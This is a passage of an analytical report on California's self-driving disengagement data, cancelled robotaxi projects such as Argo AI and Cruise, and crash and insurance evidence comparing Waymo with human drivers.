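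Luck doesn't explain every surprising result, though. Cruise had nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles in 2022, which gives an interval of roughly 50,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement, far above Waymo's 17,000. Zoox's interval for 2023 starts at about 69,000. Both leads over Waymo were real differences in the reported data. Yet Cruise lost its permits in October 2023, and it reported no disengagements for that year over more than 2.6 million test miles. Zoox wasn't among the top five robotaxi companies in the 2026 index that Axios reported.

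### What else moved the figures

The rule left companies to judge when "safe operation" had required a takeover. The Robot Report describes safety drivers who take over because they think the car is about to fail, and later simulations that show it would have coped. Some companies reported such cases and others didn't. Even the DMV did not read its rule consistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes says the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the rule was narrower.

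Cruise reported 105 disengagements in 2017, but Bigelow found that its cars were in 21 of California's 27 reported self-driving crashes that year while driving 26% of the miles. In September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. It blamed San Francisco's traffic and may have been right, since the law firm Fenwick (2020) found that in almost all collisions reported in the first half of 2020, someone had hit the self-driving car from behind. But Cruise may also have counted disengagements narrowly, and the reports alone can't show which explanation is correct.

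Some year-to-year jumps are hard to explain by engineering alone. Apple went from 1.1 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, while cutting its test miles by about 90%. Baidu's figure rose 88-fold in the same year. The Robot Report, which published the comparison, acknowledged that companies might have changed their policies and that outsiders had no way of knowing.

Where companies tested also affected their ranking. Waymo fell from first place in 2020 to seventh in 2021, when its average dropped from nearly 30,000 miles per disengagement to about 8,000. At Waymo's 2021 rate, AutoX would have had about six disengagements, and the chance of one or none would have been less than 2%, so bad luck doesn't explain the gap between the two companies. Jeffs thought Waymo's average fell because it had moved much more of its testing into San Francisco, with its dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians.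 Waymo had also nearly quadrupled its mileage. Testing on harder streets could therefore lower a company's rank, which gave companies that cared about their place a reason to avoid them. Fenwick reported that some in the industry accused competitors of moving to easier miles over time so that their numbers would look like progress.

Easy roads can't explain Cruise's lead in 2022. In 2017 it drove 125,000 of its 131,676 miles in San Francisco, and in 2020 it was still doing all its Californian testing there. The lead must have come from better software, a narrower definition of a disengagement, or both.

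A lot of driving also happened outside California. Waymo drove nearly two million miles nationwide in 2017, less than a fifth of them in California. After Baidu overtook it, Waymo explained that it ran its finished software mainly in Phoenix, where it already had thousands of riders, and used California for engineering development. Baidu had only four cars in California in 2019, but that September it launched a service with 45 robotaxis in Changsha, China.

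At the bottom of the list, low mileage per disengagement often came from deliberate takeovers. Bosch reported 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles in 2017. It told Bigelow that its three Californian cars were testing unusual situations for systems it had no near-term plans to sell. Toyota's research arm had 2,947 disengagements in 1,817 miles in 2019, and according to Fenwick it described almost all of them as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", a label that could cover anything. Other companies reported "planned" disengagements, which Fenwick notes might be faults that engineers introduced on purpose or failures they expected from immature software.

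The last distortion grew as the industry matured. Companies had to report disengagements only while testing, so when a service moved to a deployment permit, its miles dropped out of the data. Reported test miles fell from 9,068,861 in 2023 to 4,498,066 in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cruise's failure and Waymo's success both contributed to the fall. Cruise had driven 2,648,352 of the 2023 miles before its suspension, which accounts for up to 58% of the fall. Waymo alone drove 1,188,928 driverless test miles in 2023, but the whole industry reported only 552,895 in 2024, probably because Waymo now did most of its driverless driving as a commercial service.

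Even the driverless test miles that companies still reported were hard to compare with miles driven with a safety driver. Driverless test cars report few disengagements because they have no safety driver to take over, so only hardware or software faults count (Juliussen, 2024, *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023*). A California Legislature bill from the 2023–2024 session would have extended the reporting to deployed cars from July 2025, but they were still exempt in February 2026.

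### Did the companies that complained have a motive?

Waymo's change of tone looks suspicious. In February 2019, when it led the table, Waymo published a chart of its falling disengagement rate and wrote that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job" (Waymo 2019). A year later, when Baidu led, Waymo said the measure provided no relevant insights into its system and did not distinguish it from others.

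Still, Waymo was back in first place in February 2021 and dismissed the measure again, saying it offered "limited value". It had also warned in 2020 that its figures would vary with geography and software releases, and they did when it expanded into San Francisco. So Waymo probably had a motive to criticize the measure in 2020 and was still right about it.

Cruise's use of the figures is harder to defend. Its co-founder Kyle Vogt wrote in January 2020 that it was a "myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service. Thirteen months later, after Cruise's disengagement rate had halved, another executive wrote that the company was proud of the result, the Detroit News reported. Cruise also advertised that it had gone the last three months of 2020 without a reportable disengagement.

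The most telling criticism came from Baidu, whose self-driving unit, Apollo, said that comparing disengagement rates across companies was "not that meaningful" just after it had come first. Baidu still thought a company could use its rate to track its own progress, but Waymo rejected that use too.

Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora, had an obvious interest in calling the measure misguided, because Aurora managed only 95 miles per disengagement in 2019. But he also made an argument that doesn't depend on his company's position. He told Claims Journal that if the public judges companies by this number, safety drivers will feel pressure not to take over. That would make testing more dangerous while making the figures look better.

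Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, told the same outlet that some of the objections were valid and others "disingenuous", because companies weren't explaining the circumstances of each disengagement well enough. This is the best reply to the complaints about missing context, since companies were supposed to give that context under the rule and many of them used stock phrases instead.

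### A rough sort that worked

Despite these faults, the reports were good at separating serious contenders from the rest. The 2019 list has a wide gap between Pony.ai, at 6,476 miles per disengagement, and Nuro, at 2,022. Five of the 36 companies that drove in self-driving mode that year were above that gap: Baidu, Waymo, Cruise, AutoX and Pony.ai. All five went on to carry the public in cars without a driver, if AutoX's short-lived pilot counts. At least three of the other 31 have also done so: Zoox, WeRide and Tesla. Five companies picked at random from the 36 would have included about one that did.

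Navigant published its 2020 leaderboard a few weeks after the reports for 2019 came out and ranked Ford second. Ford had reported no self-driving miles in California for 2019, though its partner Argo AI was testing elsewhere. The reports for 2016, which were free and came out in early February 2017, were a better guide to who was ahead than the ranking Navigant published two months later. They already showed Waymo far ahead, while Navigant ranked it seventh, behind Ford.

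The line was easy to draw with hindsight, so it is fairer to try it on other years. In 2018 only Waymo and Cruise were above 5,000 miles per disengagement, and both passed. Brad Templeton, the consultant who had criticised Navigant's ranking, wrote at the time in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that the statistic was "messy" but that only those two had numbers suggesting real capability. In 2020 eight companies were above the line, and at least five of them passed. Argo AI failed despite having only two disengagements in 21,037 miles. Baidu was missing because it no longer reported miles. The line became less accurate as more companies reached high figures over very short distances.

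Much of the reports' evidence about who was ahead may have come from mileage alone. Waymo and Cruise drove more than 95% of the state's reported miles in 2017 and 79% in 2019. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, about the 2016 reports, noted that only those two had large, general-purpose testing programmes. Hundreds of thousands of test miles cost money, and a company has little reason to drive them with a system it doesn't expect to use. Mileage is also harder to distort than a disengagement count. But Apple drove 452,744 miles in 2023 with 3,194 disengagements, so spending on tests didn't always mean the car drove well.

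The low figures that companies explained away also look more informative now. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz were near the bottom for 2017, while Navigant ranked their partnership third. Bosch's explanation was reasonable, but the partnership has produced no driverless taxi service. When a company uses its test permits only for long-term research, outsiders can infer something about how close it is to a product.

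The reports also helped show where the technology fails. In 2018 the DMV asked eight companies for more detail about their disengagements. According to the replies listed in Edelstein (2018), *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars' Shortcomings*, a Waymo car had missed a sign forbidding right turns on red, a Cruise car had braked too weakly for a stop sign, and Baidu's cars had misread traffic lights. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used the 2022 and 2023 reports for the same purpose. Without the reports, flawed as they were, outsiders would usually have had no data. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog told Bigelow that "we have no idea what's happening in the other states".

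### The end of the reports

The DMV released what may be the last full set of disengagement reports on 20 February 2026. Companies with testing permits had driven more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Consumer Watchdog, which was attacking Uber's plans for robotaxis using Nuro's technology, compared the companies in a press release. Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro 646. Zoox had 20 disengagements and Waymo 174, enough to rule out luck as the explanation for Zoox's lead. But that lead is weak evidence of which company is ahead, because Waymo's commercial driving was no longer in the figures.

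On 28 April the state adopted new rules that drop disengagement reporting because, the DMV said, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". People who commented on the draft had asked for the change. Companies that use safety drivers must instead report failures that stop the system from doing its part of the driving reliably, and driverless operators must report cars that get stuck. From July 2026, police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

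Two of the changes address the old distortions. Companies must now report miles driven in commercial service as well as in testing, so the totals no longer leave out a successful service. They must also report hard braking during tests, which the DMV defined in its February proposal as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Sensors can measure that without human judgement, though the speed-limit threshold excludes many city streets. Companies still decide what counts as a system failure. The new counts also cover different events from the old ones, so a company's 2027 results won't be comparable with its record from the previous decade.

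## Could outsiders see which self-driving projects would be cancelled?

In April 2021 Guidehouse ranked Argo AI third among self-driving companies, and Argo had just reported good test figures in California. Its owners closed it eighteen months later. Guidehouse named Cruise a leader in early 2023, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Neither the rankings nor Argo's test figures would have warned an investor that these projects would be cancelled.

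Most self-driving companies gave up. If their number fell from well over 100 in the late 2010s to between 30 and 40 in 2024, at least six in ten stopped within about six years. If the industry started with 150 companies, between 73% and 80% did. Some of the companies left in 2024 may have been newcomers, which would make the survival rate even lower. Guidehouse Research attributes many of the start-up failures to a lack of funding as investors moved on to AI, and adds that Ford, Bosch and others shifted their engineers to work such as electric cars. Someone who knew nothing about a given company would therefore probably have been right to predict that it would give up. A useful warning sign has to distinguish the companies that stopped from similar ones that carried on.

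### Launch dates that passed

Some plans lapsed with little or no announcement. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised that a car with no steering wheel or pedals would be working in a ride-hailing service by 2021 (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). A year earlier, Ford had said it had no plans to sell that kind of vehicle (Alexander, 2016, *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future*). In April 2020 Ford moved the launch to 2022, citing the pandemic, but the car never appeared.

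GM said in January 2018 that it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2019. In July 2019 GM's subsidiary Cruise postponed its San Francisco service and gave no new date. Cruise opened driverless rides there in September 2021 and began charging for them in June 2022, but the cars still had steering wheels. In 2024 GM shelved the Origin, the vehicle Cruise had designed without a steering wheel or pedals.

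Nissan promised in 2013 to have several affordable self-driving models ready by 2020. Its customers instead got ProPILOT, which needs an attentive driver, and Nissan is still developing a robotaxi.

GM delivered a service about two and a half years late, Ford delivered nothing, and Nissan's promise is six years overdue. A missed deadline was a poor guide to which projects would deliver. In early 2020 all three looked much the same from outside, but only GM's Cruise, which had already missed its target, went on to launch a service.

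### Units that rivals bought

Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars with safety drivers in 2016, and in 2017 it agreed to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for a future driverless fleet. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona. According to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024), Uber never regained trust after that. Toyota, its supplier Denso and the technology investor SoftBank still put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit in April 2019, valuing it at $7.25 billion. In December 2020 Uber exchanged the unit, then valued at about $4 billion, for shares in Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Uber wanted to become profitable, and the pandemic had badly hurt its taxi business.

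One sign of trouble had appeared much earlier, but outsiders knew of it only through a leak. Days after the fatal crash, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo was reporting about 5,600 miles per disengagement in California. The two counts used different definitions, but the gap was far too large to be explained by that difference.

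Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted in 2016 that most of the company's rides would be in self-driving cars within five years. Lyft set up its own self-driving unit in 2017 and sold it in April 2021 to Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, for $550 million, $200 million of it up front. Lyft expected the sale to save it $100 million a year. It already offered passengers rides in other companies' self-driving cars, so outsiders could see that it didn't need to own the technology. That made the unit easy to sell, but it didn't show when Lyft would sell it.

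Two start-ups had less choice about stopping. Drive.ai, which investors valued at $200 million in 2017, ran self-driving shuttles in two Texas cities. In June 2019 it was about to close when Apple bought what remained. That same month, Starsky Robotics sent a lorry about nine miles along a Florida highway with nobody aboard. It had closed by March 2020 after failing to raise more money. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, also blamed the technology, writing that machine learning had not lived up to its hype.

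### Argo AI

Argo had much richer backers. Ford committed $1 billion in 2017. In 2020 Volkswagen completed a deal to contribute $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion, according to *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022). Argo considered listing its shares in 2021 and planned a ride-pooling service in Hamburg by 2025.

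In May 2022 Argo took the safety drivers out of some cars in Miami and Austin. The driverless cars carried Argo's employees, and members of the public who booked through Lyft rode with safety drivers. Argo therefore came close to the standard of paid public rides with nobody else aboard, but never met it. Digital Trends called the driverless rides testing, while ABI Research's *Argo.ai Is a Canary in the Coal Mine for “Robotaxi or Bust”* described them as open to regular passengers.

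The signs in Argo's last months were mixed. It laid off about 150 people in July but was advertising a new test track in South Carolina in September, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive. The chief executives who had made the Ford and Volkswagen deal had both left their companies. Shares in Aurora had fallen by about 80% that year. On 26 October Ford announced that it was closing Argo and writing off $2.7 billion.

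Explaining the decision on Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), chief executive Jim Farley said the industry had spent an estimated $100 billion or more on level 4 driving and nobody had found a profitable business at scale. Ford would put its money into driver assistance instead. Its finance chief said a return on Argo was more than five years away. Argo's failure to find new investors was probably the best warning, but Ford disclosed it only when it announced the closure. Volkswagen also left Argo but kept its Hamburg target with a different partner.

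### Cruise

Cruise had the strongest public record of any project that closed. GM bought it for $1 billion in 2016, when it had fewer than 50 people, and went on to spend more than $10 billion on it. In 2020 Cruise became the first company with a permit for driverless testing in parts of San Francisco, according to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a study by the county's transport agency, SFCTA. In 2023 the state let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city without restrictions.

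GM (2021) told investors that it was "leading the race to commercialize" self-driving cars and that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. GM's total revenue then averaged about $140 billion a year. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, repeated the forecast after Ford and Volkswagen had abandoned Argo.

Two bad signs were public by the autumn of 2023. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $1.36 billion in the same period of 2022, according to Fortune (2023). In August, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The California DMV made Cruise halve its fleet to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night while it investigated what it called "concerning incidents", according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023).

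On the night of 2 October 2023 a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Cruise later published the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over rather than an emergency stop. It also found that a mapping error had contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

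Cruise's disclosures to regulators mattered as much as the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise and GM hired to investigate, interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Cruise staff did not mention it in those meetings. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The video Cruise showed journalists stopped just before its own car hit the woman.

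The DMV gave a harsher account in its suspension order (California DMV, 2023). It wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not disclose any further movement, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel's technical checks could not establish which video the DMV had seen, so nobody outside that meeting can settle the disagreement.

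The evidence about the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is better. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the full video on 3 October, but its written report that day left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. California's utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise's admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months before it, that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and had interviewed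 no regulators.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers, but it paused all its driving nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and most of the other senior managers had left by the end of the year.

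GM's public statements gave no hint that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. For more than a year, Mathews writes, its executives kept saying that the robotaxis would soon be back and that GM was committed to Cruise. Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers in 2024 and agreed to put its cars on Uber's app. Then, on 10 December, GM (2024) announced that it would end the funding because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and it moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance, as Ford had done with some of Argo's.

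The crash probably caused the closure indirectly. Because of it, Cruise lost a year of service while Waymo kept expanding, and GM spent $1.3 billion in 2024 for almost no revenue.

### Apple and AutoX

Apple never announced a car. Its public record consisted mostly of its Californian test filings, which showed frequent disengagements. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that Apple had delayed the launch to 2028 and scaled the car down to driver assistance. A month later it reported that Apple had cancelled the project. About 2,000 people were working on it, and The New York Times put the total cost at more than $10 billion. Apple gave no public explanation. In this case the outside evidence correctly suggested trouble, since the test results were poor and the leaks were accurate.

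AutoX is almost the reverse. It was backed by the Chinese companies Alibaba and Dongfeng, ran driverless taxis in Shenzhen, and had the best disengagement figure in California for 2021. At the end of 2024 Guidehouse still ranked it one place above Pony.ai, with AutoX classed as a contender and Pony.ai in the tier below. In 2025 AutoX re-emerged as Tensor, a Californian company that plans to sell self-driving cars to private buyers. By then Pony.ai had become one of the largest robotaxi operators in the world.

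### Did any visible sign separate them from the survivors?

| Project | End | How it ended | Last notable public news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive.ai | June 2019 | Ran out of money; Apple bought it | Reports that it was seeking a buyer |
| Starsky | By March 2020 | Ran out of money | A lorry trip with nobody aboard |
| Uber's unit | December 2020 | Sold to a rival | Large job cuts across Uber |
| Lyft's unit | April 2021 | Sold to a rival | Uber's sale of its own unit |
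| Argo AI | October 2022 | Owners withdrew | Job cuts, then a new test track |
| Apple's car | February 2024 | Owner cancelled it, never shown | Reports of a delay and a simpler car |
| Cruise | December 2024 | Safety failure, then owner withdrew | Return to testing; deal with Uber |
| AutoX's taxis | By 2025 | Changed its business | "Contender" in an analysts' ranking |

Most of these projects ended for financial reasons, including those whose decline began with a crash. But companies that survived showed many of the same signs.

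Argo cut staff three months before it closed, but Nuro also cut staff in 2022 and Motional nearly disappeared in 2024, and both are still operating. At the end of 2024, Guidehouse Research named Cruise, Motional and Nuro as former leaders that had stumbled. GM closed Cruise that December, while Motional survived and, as Dnistran reported, began paid rides without a safety driver in December 2026. Falling share prices were no better as a warning. Aurora survived an 80% fall and was still fifth on Guidehouse's list in 2024. Heavy losses were no better either, since Alphabet's "Other Bets", the group of businesses that includes Waymo, lost about $4 billion in 2023, more than Cruise did.

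A serious crash followed by a suspension looks like a more promising sign that a project will be cancelled. Arizona stopped Uber's testing in March 2018, and the project ended 33 months later. California suspended Cruise in October 2023, and that project ended 14 months later. But Pony.ai recovered after California suspended its driverless permit in 2021, though its crash was less serious, as the car hit a road divider and nobody was hurt. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and this sign would not have predicted the end of the Argo, Lyft and Apple projects.

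Highly ranked projects were at most slightly more likely to survive. Of the eight companies and partnerships that Navigant called leaders in January 2018, four still had a driverless project at the end of 2024: Waymo, Volkswagen, Renault-Nissan and Aptiv (through Motional). At the industry's survival rate of 30% to 40%, we would expect two or three of the eight to last, and chance alone would produce four or more survivors about three times in ten.

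The most useful question may have been whether a project's owner could buy the technology later and keep its main business. Ford, GM, Uber and Lyft all could. When Farley closed Argo, he said "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves". Mathews observed that, after GM left, Tesla was the only American carmaker still in the robotaxi race. An outsider could have asked this question in 2017, when most analysts treated a carmaker's backing as a strength. It isn't a reliable test, though. Hyundai could also have bought the technology later, but it rescued Motional instead. The question also doesn't apply to start-ups like Starsky, which had no other business and ran out of cash.

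Outsiders could therefore see that a project was vulnerable, but seldom that it was about to end. The decisive facts were private until the day of the announcement: Argo's failed search for investors, GM's change of mind and, before that, the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging, but the regulator responsible for Cruise's permits says it was not.

### Does cancellation mean the technology was behind?

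Someone who had ranked Argo or Cruise highly could reasonably reply that an owner's decision to stop funding a project proves nothing about its cars. Ford's stated reasons concerned the whole industry, Waymo included. On the day he closed Argo, Farley praised its engineers and said Ford would take on several hundred of them. That praise alone is weak evidence, since companies tend to praise people they are trying to keep, but Argo had also run cars with no safety driver in two cities, which few companies had done by 2022. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet and earned revenue from it, but that it was unclear whether it would ever make a profit.

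An owner sees data that outsiders don't, and is less likely to walk away from a system that is nearly ready. Investors who looked at Argo and declined may have seen the same data. But they declined in 2022, when private funding for the whole sector was falling because many investors were disappointed by its slow progress, according to Guidehouse Insights. Their refusal is therefore weaker evidence about Argo than it would have been in 2019. Ford may also have misjudged how far off large driverless services were, since Waymo now operates one across 14 cities, though that doesn't show that such a service makes money.

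The cancelled projects seem to have differed a lot in quality. Uber's leaked figures and Apple's filings suggest that both companies were well behind. Argo was probably among the stronger developers. Cruise is harder to judge. By its own count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before they first injured a pedestrian, but the DMV judged them unsafe, and the crash exposed a fault in how they handled a collision. There is too little public evidence to judge Lyft, Drive.ai, Starsky and AutoX.

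People who said in 2021 that Argo would be one of the winners were wrong, but those who said it had one of the four best systems may have been right. We can't find out because the company was closed.

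## Which public signals did track self-driving capability?

The public signals that best tracked self-driving capability were rider-only miles, paid trips, permits for driverless service, crash records and insurance claims. All of them depend on sending cars into city traffic every day for years with nobody at the wheel. That was much harder than announcing a launch date, signing a partner or reporting few disengagements, which a company with a poor system could do almost as easily as a company with a good one.

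### Why a poor system can't fake it for long

A signal helps outsiders when it costs a weak company much more than a strong one. The size of the bill matters less than that difference, since a weak company can spend money too, as Apple did on a car it never showed. With driverless operation, the difference comes from crashes:

expected crash cost = miles driven × crashes per mile × cost per crash

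Suppose one system has a serious crash every 10,000 miles and another every 10 million. Both will almost certainly finish a ten-mile demonstration without a serious crash, because even the worse one has only a one in a thousand chance of having one. Over a million miles, the worse system has about 100 serious crashes and the better one probably has none. So a single trip like Starsky's nine miles in Florida is weak evidence, and the evidence gets stronger with distance. A company whose cars crash also faces lawsuits and loses permits and customers, as Cruise did in 2023.

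A self-driving company has trouble hiding its crashes because they happen on public streets. Since 2021, the Standing General Order from NHTSA, the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

Rider-only miles are miles that a car drives with no driver or safety monitor aboard, including empty trips to a pick-up. Companies count these miles themselves and don't have to publish them, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. Outsiders can still check one figure against another. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million rider-only miles a week in spring 2026, and Axios put its paid trips at more than 500,000 a week that June. That is a little under eight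 miles per trip, including the empty driving, which is believable for a city taxi.

The number of paid trips is harder to inflate in California, where the state's Public Utilities Commission collects it, than in places where outsiders must rely on the company's claims. Paid trips also show that people want the service. A company could increase trips by lowering fares, but a passenger who had a frightening ride is unlikely to book another.

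A permit for driverless service is the weakest of these signals. The regulator relies largely on evidence from the applicant, and a company can get the permit before it has driven many miles without a driver. Cruise still held its permits when it had the crash that ended its service. The lack of a permit is ambiguous too. Axios reported in June 2026 that regulatory restrictions were limiting Tesla's expansion, so the small number of cities Tesla serves is partly due to regulation.

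### Crash comparisons with human drivers

The most detailed evidence about any driverless fleet comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million rider-only miles. The researchers sorted the crashes in Waymo's federal reports into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections. The human benchmark came from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, and included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, without freeways.

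They then weighted the human crash rate towards the areas where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in some parts of a city than others. They also raised the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police.

Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to the summary in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

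Waymo has a stake in these results, but one of its choices, the correction for unreported crashes, does not affect them much. Waymo's safety data page, which uses the same method, gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars through June 2026 and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%.

It is easy to compare robotaxi and human crash rates in the wrong units. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the national crash rate makes the company look about 1.7 times as bad as it should.

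For the earlier version of this study, Waymo (2023) announced reductions of 85% in injury crashes and 57% in police-reported crashes over its first seven million miles. The published figures were 80% and 55%, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

IIHS has since checked Waymo's advantage independently. Its researchers took the federal reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of those reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06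 for human drivers.

IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

Both studies rely on Waymo's own mileage count. But Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than threefold to erase the advantage IIHS found, and a regulator, insurer or former employee would probably notice an error that large.

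In February 2026, five months before the IIHS study, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (Fortune, 2026). The IIHS result resolves much of that doubt for Waymo, but equivalent human trips are still hard to identify. The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, and Waymo's comparison doesn't adjust for time of day. Careful, sober drivers would be a harder standard, but no public data show how many miles they drive.

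### What insurers saw

People who are injured by a car, or whose property it damages, can claim against the car's liability insurance, and they have a financial reason to do so whatever the car's owner would prefer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises two studies of these claims that Waymo worked on with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers.

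Swiss Re's first study of Waymo's insurance claims covered 3.8 million miles. Its second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers in the same postal areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance features, Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer, so its advantage was not limited to comparisons with older cars.

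Swiss Re's involvement is reassuring because an insurer that underestimates risk loses money. But Waymo was a partner in the work, and liability claims leave out crashes in which nobody blames the Waymo car.

### From safer than people to ahead of rivals

All these comparisons are between Waymo and human drivers. Outsiders need the same figures for Waymo's competitors to judge who is ahead, and mostly can't get them. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but couldn't calculate crash rates without mileage data.

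*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that reports crashes. This can show which kinds of crash a fleet is good at avoiding, but not how often the fleet crashes.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, using mileage that California's utilities commission had collected. Waymo had driven about a million miles there without a driver and Cruise about 750,000, and Cruise's crash rate was higher. In early 2023 the two companies looked similar on the simpler test of whether they carried the public without a driver, so the crash rate added information. But the paper came out in March 2024, five months after California had suspended Cruise.

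### When the signal singled Waymo out

Waymo's public record can be compared with what analysts and journalists thought at the time. The trip counts come from eWeek, Fortune, Axios and Levin's *Waymo Hits 200,000 Paid Trips Per Week Before Tesla Even Gets Started* (2025). The mileage comes from Waymo, partly as reported in Quartz's *Tesla is racing to a robotaxi future. Waymo is already there* and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

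| Date | Waymo's driverless record | Rankings and press |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2018 | Tests with nobody aboard | Navigant: second, behind GM |
| 2019 | No public driverless service yet | Navigant: first, by 0.1 points |
| 2020 | Public driverless service opens in Phoenix | Navigant: first |
| First half of 2023 | 10,000 paid trips a week in May | Guidehouse: second to Mobileye; ABI Research: fifth |
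| August 2024 | About 100,000 paid trips a week | Guidehouse's 2024 edition: first |
| February 2025 | 200,000 paid trips a week | Levin's headline gives Waymo the lead over Tesla |
| June 2025 | 71 million miles | Quartz: "already there" |
| September 2025 | 127 million miles | Guidehouse, end of 2025: first |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million miles; over 500,000 paid trips a week | Autnmy AI: first |

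Driverless tests distinguished Waymo from its competitors by January 2018, two to three years before it opened a public service. Navigant did not rank Waymo first until 2019, and Navigant's successor moved it out of first place in 2023. Analysts did not consistently rank Waymo first until 2024, about six years after the driverless tests. The 2025 headlines are a less reliable guide to press opinion because they come from only two outlets.

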